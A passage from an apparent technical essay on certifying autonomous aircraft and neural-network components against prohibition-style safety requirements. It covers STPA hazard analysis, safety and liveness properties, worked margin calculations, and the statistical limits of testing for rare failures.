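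Scarinci and colleagues deliberately kept the hazards broad. "Air pressure too high or too low", for example, covers the cabin, the ducts and the supply used to start the engines. They argue that a more detailed list would be very long and certainly incomplete, and that a two-word phrase such as "high pressure" is easier to check against each command. Their five hazards still correspond to things the air system is supposed to do, such as keeping the air clean and at the right temperature, so applying STPA to part of an aircraft still depends on knowing what that part is for.

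The same analysis shows that a search for failures can miss hazards that arise while every component is working as its designers intended. On a hot day, for example, the air conditioning may draw a lot of air from the engines during take-off, just when the engines need it for thrust. Analysts using STPA look for this case because they treat drawing air as a command and have to ask when giving that command would be unsafe.

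Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* applies STPA to the wheel brake system used as the worked example in ARP 4761, the industry's guide to conventional safety assessment. A related MIT report, quoted in the mailing-list post *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA identified hazards that the conventional process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. STPA's developers made this comparison themselves, on a textbook example.

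The FAA later sponsored a broader trial, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard assessments. They learned what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had analyzed them. They reported finding real flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

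That is a better test than a textbook example, because the participants did not know the answers. But most of the published findings are participants' survey opinions, and nobody ran STPA on a full certification project. Thomas also co-wrote the method's standard guide, the *STPA Handbook* (2018), with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. Most participants thought STPA would have caught the flaws in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew about those flaws from the two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

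Thomas and Van Houdt add that an STPA team needs a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large projects. The method organises the search, but the quality of the resulting list still depends on who carries out the search.

### The Have Leash analysis

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft, either a modified F-16 or a Learjet, into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The network would learn by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good behaviour. A run-time assurance system would correct the network's commands if they threatened a collision or an exit from the test range, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

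The team began with five accidents: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. It identified six hazards from these and wrote a safety constraint for each hazard.

| Hazard | Accidents it can lead to | Safety constraint | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the ground | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft | Keep the minimum separation | Negative |
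| The aircraft goes out of control | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft | Stay under control | Negative |
| The aircraft leaves the permitted airspace | All except mission failure | Do not leave the permitted airspace | Negative |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too violently for the pilot or the structure | Injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft | Do not manoeuvre so violently | Negative |
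| The aircraft loses test data before anyone can offload it | Mission failure | Store the data until someone offloads it | Positive |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Mission failure | Carry out the planned operations | Positive |

Only the constraints on airspace and violent manoeuvres contain the words "shall not" in the original. Those on separation and control are worded positively, but a parked aircraft would comply with both, so they are also prohibitions. The last two hazards are failures to act, and their constraints require the aircraft to perform a function.

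Hobbs and colleagues keep the two omissions, though an authority concerned only with safety might want to delete them. They do so partly because a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to more risk. Keeping the omissions also limits when the safety system can intervene. If the only hazards were collisions and boundary violations, a run-time assurance system could comply by overriding the network all the time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the system to activate only when necessary, and they count it as a problem if a safety pilot takes over too early or too late.

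The separation hazard shows how the analysis moves from the table to a design requirement. In the control diagram, the network sends a desired command for pitch, roll, yaw and speed to the run-time assurance system. That system corrects the command if necessary and passes it to a switch that selects between the automatic commands and the safety pilot's. One unsafe control action is that the run-time assurance system sends no command when one is needed to keep the aircraft apart.

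The team then asked how this could happen. One possible cause is a lost data connection, which a search for failures would also find. Another is that a crew member turns the run-time assurance off in flight and turns it back on when the aircraft are already too close. The system may then have no safe command left to send, even though nothing has broken. The team therefore required the crew's interface to check for an existing violation and alert the crew before they turn the system back on.

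Mismatched units are another cause that involves no broken part. If the run-time assurance system commands 300 feet per second and the switch reads the number as knots, the aircraft's target speed will be almost 70 per cent higher than intended. Each program may still meet its own specification, so the team wrote a requirement for the connection between them.

The analysis of the neural network itself is much thinner. The team traced its unsafe commands to one cause, training that does not account for the safety constraints, and called for penalties during training or for training with the run-time assurance switched on. This does not address the problem Cofer demonstrated with afternoon light, that of a network in a situation unlike any in its training. STPA can identify which commands would be dangerous, but it is much less help in predicting when the network will issue them. Hobbs and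 colleagues describe these requirements as work in progress.

The team also found that some undesirable behaviour doesn't suit a strict prohibition. A quick pass through the lead aircraft's jet wash may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The team called such cases soft safety constraints. They would influence the network's training, and the safety pilot would watch for violations, but the run-time assurance system would not enforce them. Without a pilot aboard, someone would have to decide in advance how long the aircraft could stay in the jet wash.

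Many of the other requirements also rely on the safety pilot. The run-time assurance must alert the pilot if it fails, and the switch must give the pilot control if it receives no signal. These measures make sense for a flight test, but they would not work on an aircraft in which nobody can take control, so the analysts would have to repeat much of the lower-level work. The four prohibitions at the top would need much less change.

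### Hazard mining

Engineers can apply STPA before any software exists. Once they have a program to run, they can also search its behaviour for outcomes that nobody thought to forbid. *Effectively Defining "Shall Not" Requirements* (Voas and Laplante, 2010) describes a process called hazard mining, which starts when engineers first gather requirements and continues through system integration and testing.

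*Protecting Against What You Have Forgotten About* (Voas, 1997) had earlier recommended fault injection for the testing stage of this process. In fault injection, testers corrupt a program's internal state while it runs. They first define the kinds of output that would be dangerous, then check whether the corrupted program produces any. Because this list may be incomplete, a person then reviews the outputs that seemed acceptable. If the person finds a dangerous one, the engineers add it to the specification.

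Suppose testers corrupt the altitude reading in a collision-avoidance program. They have prohibited commands that steer towards other aircraft, and the program gives none. Instead, it switches between ordering a climb and ordering a descent every second. No rule prohibits this, but a pilot reading the output would see that the aircraft could lose control, and the engineers could then prohibit rapid reversals.

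In *Software hazard mining*, Voas (1999) admits that the manual part makes the technique less than foolproof. He also acknowledges a common suspicion that the testers invented the corruption and it may never occur in service. That is a fair criticism of fault injection as a way to estimate risk, but it matters less here because an outcome can deserve a prohibition even if an artificial corruption first produced it.

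Neural networks make it harder to find the outcomes to prohibit. A network that steers an aircraft mostly produces ordinary commands, such as a gentle left turn, which is dangerous only if something is on the left. Reviewers would therefore have to examine simulated flights as well as lists of outputs, and they could still miss a danger that the simulator does not represent.

### A crop sprayer with nobody aboard

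The hazards that belong on the list depend heavily on what the aircraft will do and where. NASA's *Mock Certification Basis for an Unmanned Rotorcraft for Precision Agricultural Spraying* (2015) examines this by drawing up requirements for an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 1,000 pounds, as if it were going through type certification. The helicopter would spray fields of up to 160 acres in sparsely populated country. It would fly a few feet above the crops and never higher than 400 feet, inside a boundary that the operator kept clear of people.

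This concept of operations, a description of how and where people will use the aircraft, changed which outcomes mattered. Part 27, the US rules for small helicopters, aims to prevent the loss of the aircraft because people are inside, but a sprayer that crashes in an empty field may hurt nobody. The researchers identified 15 main hazards and checked each Part 27 rule against them, keeping some rules, editing others and condensing many into broader requirements.

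Part 27 had no applicable rule for four of the hazards: the helicopter could leave its permitted area, fail to avoid people on the ground, fail to avoid other aircraft, or lose its command radio link. When a pilot is aboard, operating rules and the pilot's judgement deal with most of these hazards. The sprayer had no pilot aboard, so it had to be designed to avoid people and stay inside its boundary.

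The narrower operation also concealed a hazard. A broken rotor blade could fly out of the empty field and hit someone, which the researchers missed at first because a crash inside the field seemed harmless. The Part 27 rules on structure and control had been preventing this as a side effect of protecting the people aboard. The researchers call this hazard masking. Before engineers drop a rule whose original purpose no longer applies, they need to find out what else it prevents. The boundary also has to allow for how far debris can travel.

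The researchers struggled to decide how general each requirement should be. One Part 27 rule forbids take-offs that need exceptional piloting skill, which means little without a pilot. They combined it with others, 38 paragraphs in all, into a short set of requirements on control and stability. One of these requires design margins that prevent the rotors from touching the ground, obstacles or the rest of the helicopter. This requirement preserves the purpose of the old rules and lets the designer choose how to achieve it, but it does not specify how to judge whether an autopilot complies.

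Avoiding obstacles raised the same problem. US operating rules require pilots to stay vigilant so they can "see and avoid" other aircraft. Trained pilots know what this means, but software needs a more explicit requirement. Yet requiring a camera on the helicopter would rule out a good system that uses observers on the ground. The researchers instead required a detection range long enough for a simple manoeuvre, such as hovering or landing. This permitted at least five ways of dividing the work between the helicopter and the ground.

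However, the word "sufficient" does not set a numerical threshold. The researchers expected the manufacturer and the authority to turn the general requirements into specific ones for each design. The general wording gives designers more freedom, but it postpones some of the hardest decisions until the authority assesses a particular aircraft.

### The hazard nobody listed

The most serious objection to certifying against prohibitions is that certification does not cover hazards missing from the list, because of the verification gap Jahanian describes. A list of functions can also be incomplete, but people often discover a missing function when they try to use the aircraft, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

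Supporters of STPA can reply that a top-down analysis makes omissions less likely because it starts from a few accidents that everyone recognises. For the list to be complete, every route to an accident must pass through at least one listed hazard. Engineers can test this by trying to imagine each accident happening without any of the listed hazards. In Have Leash, a cockpit fire could injure the pilot while the aircraft kept its distance, stayed under control inside the range, flew gently, saved its data and followed the plan. The analysis reasonably left out fire because it covered the experimental control system, not the whole aircraft. The list is therefore complete only within that scope, and somebody has to check that other analyses cover the rest.

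The starting list also depends on experience, and there are fewer precedents for an entirely new kind of aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues took their first three hazards from earlier studies of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. The hazard of violent manoeuvres came from the requirements for a system that automatically prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

Analysts can also miss things later in the analysis. The control diagram may lack a connection. The Have Leash team found while working through the commands that its diagram needed more feedback signals. STPA also has no rule for deciding when analysts have thought of every cause of an unsafe command. These omissions matter less if the authority certifies against the hazard itself, because a monitor that measures the distance to the lead aircraft can intervene regardless of why the network steered towards it. This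 does not hold for causes that also make the monitor's measurement wrong, such as an incorrect position report from the lead aircraft.

Another reply is to limit where and when the aircraft may fly, which removes hazards without detailed analysis. The Have Leash team assumed daylight, good visibility, no nearby traffic except a photography aircraft, and a minimum altitude that ruled out hitting terrain. If anything unexpected happened, the human pilots would take control and end the test, but the team had to assume that a pilot or someone on the ground would notice. An autonomous aircraft would have to detect for itself when its operating limits no longer held, possibly because of something nobody had listed.

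Boundaries can also fail. In August 2010 an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Such limits suit a crop sprayer, which can work over an empty field, but they are much less useful for an air taxi, because its passengers want to go where other people are.

Authorities can also add to the list by learning from aircraft in service. The FAA gave accidents and incidents in service as one reason for its 2024 changes to the system safety rules. According to slides by Thomas (2018), Airbus reduced the load the software required as evidence of a landing from 6.3 tons to 2 tons, but only after the fatal accident at Warsaw.

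Near misses could provide earlier warning, since an aircraft will usually enter a hazardous state more often than it has an accident. But a computer that records violations of the listed prohibitions will not record a violation of a prohibition missing from the list. The crew of a conventional aircraft might notice something odd and report it, but when nobody is aboard, someone has to search the data afterwards without knowing what to look for.

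Small fleets also reveal unlisted hazards slowly. Suppose 50 drones each fly 1,000 hours a year, and an unlisted hazard causes an accident once in a million flight hours on average. The chance of at least one such accident in the first year is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent, so the operator would probably finish the year without one and the hazard would still be missing from the list.

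## Writing a prohibition that can be checked

Hazard analysis produces rules such as "the aircraft must not leave the field". A tester given only that sentence does not know whether a rotor tip over the fence counts as leaving, how accurately the aircraft must locate the fence, or whether the rule still holds in a gale. Constraints from STPA are often just as general. Engineers must restate such rules in terms of something they can measure before anyone can show that an aircraft complies.

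### Choosing what to measure

Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, writes a checkable prohibition for an air traffic control system. Whether a mid-air collision happens depends partly on the pilots' alertness and skill, which the system does not control, so Rushby prohibits the hazard instead of the accident. Aircraft must not come closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers can measure both distances and see a violation before anyone is hurt.

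Read literally, this wording prohibits one aircraft from flying 5,000 feet above another, because the two are less than two miles apart horizontally. The danger arises only when both distances are too small at once. To prevent this kind of mistake, the *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional body, includes a rule to adopt a fixed convention for "and" and "or". Its other rules include stating conditions explicitly, giving a range of values for each quantity, and avoiding escape clauses such as "so far as is possible". Its list of vague terms to avoid includes "sufficient", the word NASA's researchers used for their crop sprayer's detection range.

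INCOSE also advises against using "not" and absolutes such as "never", but a prohibition can be written without either. "The aircraft shall remain inside the field" avoids "not", and a permitted rate of occurrence can replace "never". INCOSE's advice to leave out the implementation unless there is a reason to constrain it favours prohibitions.

The aircraft must also be able to sense the quantity. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. Emergency braking in a self-driving car is harder, because the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, and stopping for everything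 would make the car almost useless. A camera image contains the necessary information, but extracting it requires a learned component.

Prohibitions on autonomous aircraft vary in how reliably they can be checked. Satellite positioning can measure an aircraft's distance from a surveyed fence without any learned component. Measuring its distance from a glider that carries no transponder may require a neural network to recognise the glider, in which case the check is no more reliable than the network.

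### Safety and liveness

Logicians would call "the aircraft never leaves the field" a safety property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used this term for a statement that something will not happen, and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen. In one of his examples, one program adds messages to a buffer of limited size while another removes them. "The first program never adds a message to a full buffer" is a safety property, while "a program eventually finishes" is a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do, and liveness as what it must eventually do.

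Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions based on what a partial record of behaviour can prove. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, σ. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates it contains a point of no return:

if σ violates P, then there is some i for which σᵢβ violates P, whatever β is.

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run, and β is any continuation. If an aircraft crosses the fence at 10:42, nothing it does later can undo the violation, so a recording that stops at 10:42 is enough to prove it. No finite recording can prove that a liveness property such as "the aircraft eventually lands" has failed, because some continuation would always satisfy it, even if the aircraft has been circling for six hours.

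Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses a prohibition as □¬bad. The box □ means "always", ¬ means "not", and "bad" stands for the prohibited state. A diamond, ◇, means "eventually", so ◇landed is the liveness property that the aircraft lands at some point. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write a rule on minimum distance as

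□(dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min),

where d_min is the smallest permitted distance.

Logicians and engineers mean different things by "safety". Sogokon and colleagues point out that a requirement on which lives depend can be a liveness property, such as one requiring the system to reach a certain state. Conversely, "the display never shows the wrong logo" is a safety property in the logical sense, even though it protects nobody.

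A requirement that permits some violations may or may not be a safety property, depending on how it states the limit. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) write in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* that absolute safety is generally unachievable, or at least very expensive, so aviation sets acceptable rates instead. "The aircraft leaves the field no more than three times this season" is still a safety property, because a fourth exit proves a violation. "No more than once in 100,000 flight hours", taken as a long-run average, is not a safety property. Two exits in the first week would make compliance look unlikely, but enough flying without exits could bring the average back down. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) extend the classification from yes-or-no properties to numerical ones in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*. A certifier can use one recording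 to prove that an aircraft left the field, but needs statistics from many flights to assess a claim about how often it leaves.

### Duties with a deadline

Many of a pilot's duties look like liveness properties. "The aircraft shall respond to a command from air traffic control" sets no time limit, so an aircraft that has ignored the controller for an hour has not yet broken the rule. With a limit of 10 seconds, the rule becomes

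□(command → ◇[0,10] response),

where the arrow means "if … then" and the brackets give the permitted time in seconds. Now a recording that contains a command followed by more than 10 seconds of silence proves a violation.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that requiring a response within a set time has many characteristics of a safety property, although requiring a response at some unspecified time is a classic liveness property. His explanation is that time keeps advancing. If an aircraft must respond within 10 seconds, the deadline will pass whatever the aircraft does, and a later response cannot undo the violation.

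Engineers can rewrite many duties as prohibitions. "Respond to commands" becomes "no command shall go unanswered for more than 10 seconds", and "land when the battery is low" becomes "the aircraft shall not stay airborne for more than five minutes after the low-battery warning". A simple monitor with a clock can check both prohibitions.

Rewording a duty as a prohibition can miss the duty's purpose. A drone could obey "no parcel shall still be aboard 30 minutes after take-off" by dropping the parcel in a river. That sentence is a safety property in formal logic, but the customer wants the parcel delivered, and a positive requirement describes this better.

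Someone also has to justify the deadline. Rushby derives one from a prohibition on a car and a train being on a level crossing at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor detects the train 600 metres away and the train travels at up to 40 m/s. The train then takes at least 15 seconds to reach the crossing. If the gate takes 8 seconds to close and a car that slips under it needs another 4 seconds to get clear, the controller must start closing the gate within 3 seconds of detecting the train.

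### Keeping an aircraft inside a field

The same kind of calculation can make "must not leave the field" testable. Suppose a small multirotor is flying straight towards the fence at 20 m/s (all the figures in this example are invented). It needs 1 second to register its position, decide to stop and begin braking, after which it slows at 4 m/s². For a speed v, a delay τ and a braking rate a, the stopping distance is

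vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 1 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 20 + 50 = 70 metres.

The position reading may be wrong by up to 10 metres, so the aircraft must react when it measures 80 metres to the fence. A requirement based on this might read:

> While airborne, the aircraft shall remain inside the surveyed field boundary, leaving it no more than once in 100,000 flight hours on average. When the measured distance to the boundary ahead falls to 80 metres, the aircraft shall begin braking within 1 second and slow at 4 m/s² or more until it stops. The 80-metre distance assumes a ground speed of no more than 20 m/s and a position error of no more than 10 metres.

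The first paragraph is the prohibition, which would suit any aircraft, while the second applies only to this design. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it would have to turn away. At 20 m/s and a 30-degree bank, its turning radius is about 71 metres, and with the same delay and position error it would have to react at about 101 metres. Because the prohibition is separate, the aeroplane's designer can comply with it in a different way.

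The aircraft must react early because being inside the fence now does not guarantee that it will be inside a moment later. An aircraft 5 metres from the fence and heading for it at 20 m/s has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. To prove that a program would never do something, Lamport looked for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no later step can make false. Being inside the fence is not an invariant, but being far enough inside to stop is one, provided that the aircraft brakes in time. Some engineers apply the same idea when they use barrier functions to enforce prohibitions in flight.

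The 80-metre figure is valid only if all its assumptions hold. In a tailwind of 5 m/s, an aircraft with an airspeed of 20 m/s can reach a ground speed of 25 m/s. Braking distance increases with the square of ground speed, so it rises by more than half. The table assumes that the aircraft still reacts at 80 metres and has the worst-case position error.

| Change | Distance at which the aircraft should react | How far outside the field it could stop |
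|---|---|---|
| None | 80 m | 0 m |
| Full spray tank cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 97 m | 17 m |
| Slower position sensor adds 1 s of delay | 100 m | 20 m |
| Tailwind of 5 m/s | 113 m | 33 m |
| Tailwind and slower sensor together | 138 m | 58 m |

The position error needs similar scrutiny. Makers of positioning equipment often quote the error that 95 per cent of readings stay within. If the 10 metres is such a figure and the errors follow a normal distribution, one reading in 20 will be off by more than 10 metres, and about one in ten million by more than 27 metres. Real errors can be larger still, for example when a signal bounces off a building. A limit of one exit in 100,000 hours therefore needs a margin based on these rare errors.

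Larger margins reduce the space the operator can use. A square field of 160 acres, the largest that NASA's sprayer was meant to treat, is about 805 metres across, and an 80-metre strip around the edge takes up more than a third of it. Designers can recover most of that space by calculating the margin from the aircraft's actual ground speed. At 10 m/s the aircraft needs only about 33 metres, so it can spray near the fence if it flies slowly. This method also accounts for the tailwind, as long as the aircraft measures its speed over the ground and not through the air.

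A requirement that applies only under stated assumptions does not restrict the aircraft when those assumptions fail. For example, an aircraft complies with "if the wind is below 5 m/s, the aircraft shall remain inside the field" wherever it goes in stronger wind, because in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. The specification therefore needs a further rule for when an assumption fails, such as a ban on taking off in stronger winds and a time limit for landing if the wind picks up. The aircraft or its operator must then be able to measure the wind.

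### The aircraft that never takes off

Critics can fairly object that an aircraft unable to fly would meet a specification made only of prohibitions, since a parked aircraft complies with all of them.

In some industries this hardly matters to safety, because stopping is safe. Rushby describes a program that protects a nuclear reactor by comparing measurements with their limits. A naive version first marks every measurement as normal, then flags those that are too high. If it stalls halfway, it may miss a dangerous one. A safer version starts with every measurement flagged and clears those it finds to be normal, so a stall shuts the reactor down, which makes the plant unreliable but not unsafe. Aircraft flight control is Rushby's leading example of a system with "no safe alternative to normal service".

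Once an aircraft has taken off, it has to act to comply with prohibitions. A multirotor falls if it switches off its motors. If it hovers with 25 minutes of battery left, it has to land within 25 minutes or it will hit the ground out of control. Together, the prohibitions therefore require it to land, although none of them mentions landing. It must also choose where to land, because other prohibitions protect the people below.

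Landing at once is not always a safe default either. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link, and so could land on a delivery robot moving around below. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the same drone with the same software is more likely to land on the robot in a city than in a suburb. A limit on the probability of this hazard therefore has to specify the surroundings to which it applies. Bakirtzis and colleagues consider, as one remedy, having the drone land on prescribed rooftops, away from the robot.

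This answers the objection for an aircraft in flight, but prohibitions still give it no reason to take off or do anything useful. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and only in special cases is the liveness part trivial. Sogokon and colleagues show how the two commonly combine for a vehicle with somewhere to go:

(◇[0,T] Target) ∧ (□[0,T] Safe),

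which means that the vehicle reaches its target within time T and stays in a safe state throughout that time. (The symbol ∧ means "and".) Deleting the left half leaves a specification that a parked aircraft satisfies.

The authority needs to set and check positive requirements for functions that an aircraft needs perhaps once in its life, such as landing after an engine failure, because a buyer may never find out that they are missing. It can leave everyday functions to customers, who notice when those are missing and won't buy an aircraft that refuses to fly.

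### Rules written for pilots

An autonomous aircraft must obey other rules besides prohibitions on hazards. Patchett and colleagues distinguish between an aircraft that is "safe to fly", which depends on its design, and one that is "flown safely", which depends on how it operates. The Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of a highway code, concern the second. Patchett and colleagues suggest simulating many situations and scoring the decision-making software on how well it follows these rules, but a computer can do the scoring only if the rules are exact.

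The British version is about 15,000 words of ordinary prose, and Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise the whole document. They describe how Webster and colleagues tried to translate three of its rules into temporal logic and check them against a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system. Under these rules, two aircraft that approach head-on and are in danger of colliding must both turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must turn left unless told otherwise, and an aircraft must not taxi without permission.

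The taxiing rule is the easiest to express: □(taxiing → permission). For the head-on rule, someone must decide what angle of approach counts as "head-on" and what distance counts as "danger". If the limit is 10 degrees, sensor errors could make one aircraft measure 9 degrees and the other 11, so they would apply different rules to the same encounter. Pilots cope with this by watching what the other aircraft does. "Vicinity" must be defined as a distance, and "unless told otherwise" requires software that can understand the controller.

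Every such decision adds something to the original rule. If engineers choose badly, they may prove that the aircraft follows their version of the rule while it breaks the one that pilots follow. Some rules are even harder to formalise. Sogokon and colleagues regard requirements that refer to a pilot's level of skill as beyond present methods. US rules also require pilots to be vigilant, and nobody has a unit for vigilance. But the purpose of vigilance is to prevent collisions, which Sogokon and colleagues say engineers can readily formalise. A prohibition on collisions is therefore easier to check than the duty of vigilance it replaces.

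### Rules without exceptions and outcomes that must be rare

A good pilot may sometimes need to break even an exact rule. Myers and Saigol (2020) address this problem for cars in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. Society accepts that drivers may break most road rules to avoid a crash, so a scoring program that failed a car for every infringement would penalise good driving. They therefore use both prescriptive rules, where a single violation fails the whole system, and risk-based rules, which limit how often undesirable outcomes may occur.

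Their prescriptive rule allows no collisions when all other road users behave reasonably. If someone else behaves unreasonably, a crash may be unavoidable, so the program scores its severity instead. It also scores the severity of thin safety margins and inconsiderate driving. Traffic rules are tested both ways. The car must obey them when others behave reasonably, but breaking one to escape somebody else's mistake only adds to its severity score.

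Myers and Saigol considered comparing each car with a reference driving program. They rejected this partly because the regulator would have to build and verify the program itself, and partly because manufacturers might copy it. The second reason also favours prohibitions.

Under the risk-based rules, the regulator sets a maximum rate λ for each level of severity, and no type of scenario may cause events at least that severe more often than λ. The tester also needs to know how often the scenario arises. Suppose, with invented figures, that another aircraft fails to give way to a drone once in 1,000 flight hours, and that the permitted rate of collisions from this cause is one in ten million hours. The drone may then collide in at most 10⁻⁷/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ of these encounters, or one in 10,000. The outcome of one simulated encounter does not prove whether the drone complies, so testers have to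 combine many encounters, weighted by how likely each is. The limit applies separately to each type of scenario, so the total risk also depends on how many types the regulator defines.

The head-on rule, which has both aircraft turn right, shows why aircraft need some prescriptive rules as well as limits on outcomes. If the only requirement were to avoid a collision, each aircraft could choose its own manoeuvre. One might turn right and the other left, which would take both to the same side and keep them on course for each other. Turning right works because each pilot knows the other will do the same. An autonomous aircraft should follow this convention even if its software calculates that a left turn would be slightly better, and depart from it only when the other aircraft has clearly failed to turn right.

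## Checking a learned component before flight

Before an aircraft enters service, the applicant must show that it complies with each prohibition. A learned component has no detailed requirements for reviewers to trace, so most of the evidence must come from its behaviour. Engineers can run the component many times and count violations, prove mathematical statements about it, or search for conditions that make it fail. How much they can establish depends on how rare the prohibited outcome has to be and on whether they can describe that outcome in terms of the component's inputs.

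### Testing for rare events

If a component runs for n hours without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n per hour. Testers therefore need about 3 billion hours without a violation to show a rate below one in a billion per hour. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take more than 3,400 years to log those hours. If testers see one violation, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

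This formula assumes that the trials are independent and that test conditions match those in service. Suppose a drone's traffic detector always misses white gliders against cloud. Testers could fly for 10,000 hours under blue skies without discovering this. Many hours over one airfield with the same few aircraft also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent hours, because each hour largely repeats the last. The formula also assumes that the component stays the same, so retraining it restarts the count.

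Testing can support less demanding reliability targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose target was one failure in 10,000 demands. For 99 per cent confidence that the system meets this target, testers need about 46,000 independent demands without a failure, and they can simulate these demands. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that further testing can be futile unless an assessor also has evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a run of successes, such as tests that resemble each other.

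No manufacturer tests an airliner for close to 3 billion hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) puts flight testing before certification at perhaps 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make 100 million to a billion flights in service. It suggests that the authority initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

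That argument also needs prior reason to believe that the software has no faults, which normally comes from development assurance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a related calculation for self-driving cars, in which high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free mileage needed to a feasible level. This is hard to apply to a camera network, because even a good one gets some images wrong. Any prior confidence would have to come from how the rest of the aircraft handles those errors.

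### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification procedure for AI systems that borrows from aviation. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations, ε, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then samples the network's behaviour within that range, and the network passes if an upper bound on its failure probability is no greater than δ. The authority has to state publicly how much risk it accepts, and anyone can repeat the test against the same δ without access to the network's internals.

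The sampling uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an image, generates random variations of it, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each variation. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the network's confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images in a category such as "pedestrian", averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

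Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample needed to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ with 99 per cent confidence. It does, but they do not give the answer. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the inequality states that

P(true average − sample average ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

In the best case the sample average is zero, so t can be the full 10⁻⁹. Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives

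n = ln(100)/(2t²) ≈ 4.6/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

Testers who count failures and see none can use an exact bound instead. They need (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ to be no more than 0.01, which takes about 4.6 billion trials.

| Failure probability to rule out, with 99% confidence | Failure-free trials under the exact bound | Trials under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | About 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 46,000 | About 230 million |
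| 1 in a billion | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million images per second, 4.6 billion trials would take 77 minutes and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many trials because it covers any spread of values between 0 and 1 and does not use the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative, but it is unusable at 10⁻⁹. Even the exact bound requires 4.6 billion independent images that represent real service, and a developer cannot get those by adding noise to a few thousand photographs.

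RoMA can work with small samples because it assumes a normal distribution, but its estimate for a one-in-a-billion event is an extrapolation. Such an event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples provide almost no data beyond four. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 per cent of exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks. In a test on language models, it estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent when the true figure was 94.61. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.0017 is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

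The procedure also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even without added noise. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car's emergency braking system but report no measured failure rate. They also warn that sampling may miss a narrow group of inputs with catastrophic results, and that the certificate does not cover conditions outside ε.

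The units in their example also don't match. It sets δ at 10⁻⁹ per operational hour, but the tools measure failures per varied image. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If one wrong answer were enough to cause the hazard, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour. If the hazard required several wrong answers in a row, the rate might be far lower.

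### From a hazard rate to an error rate

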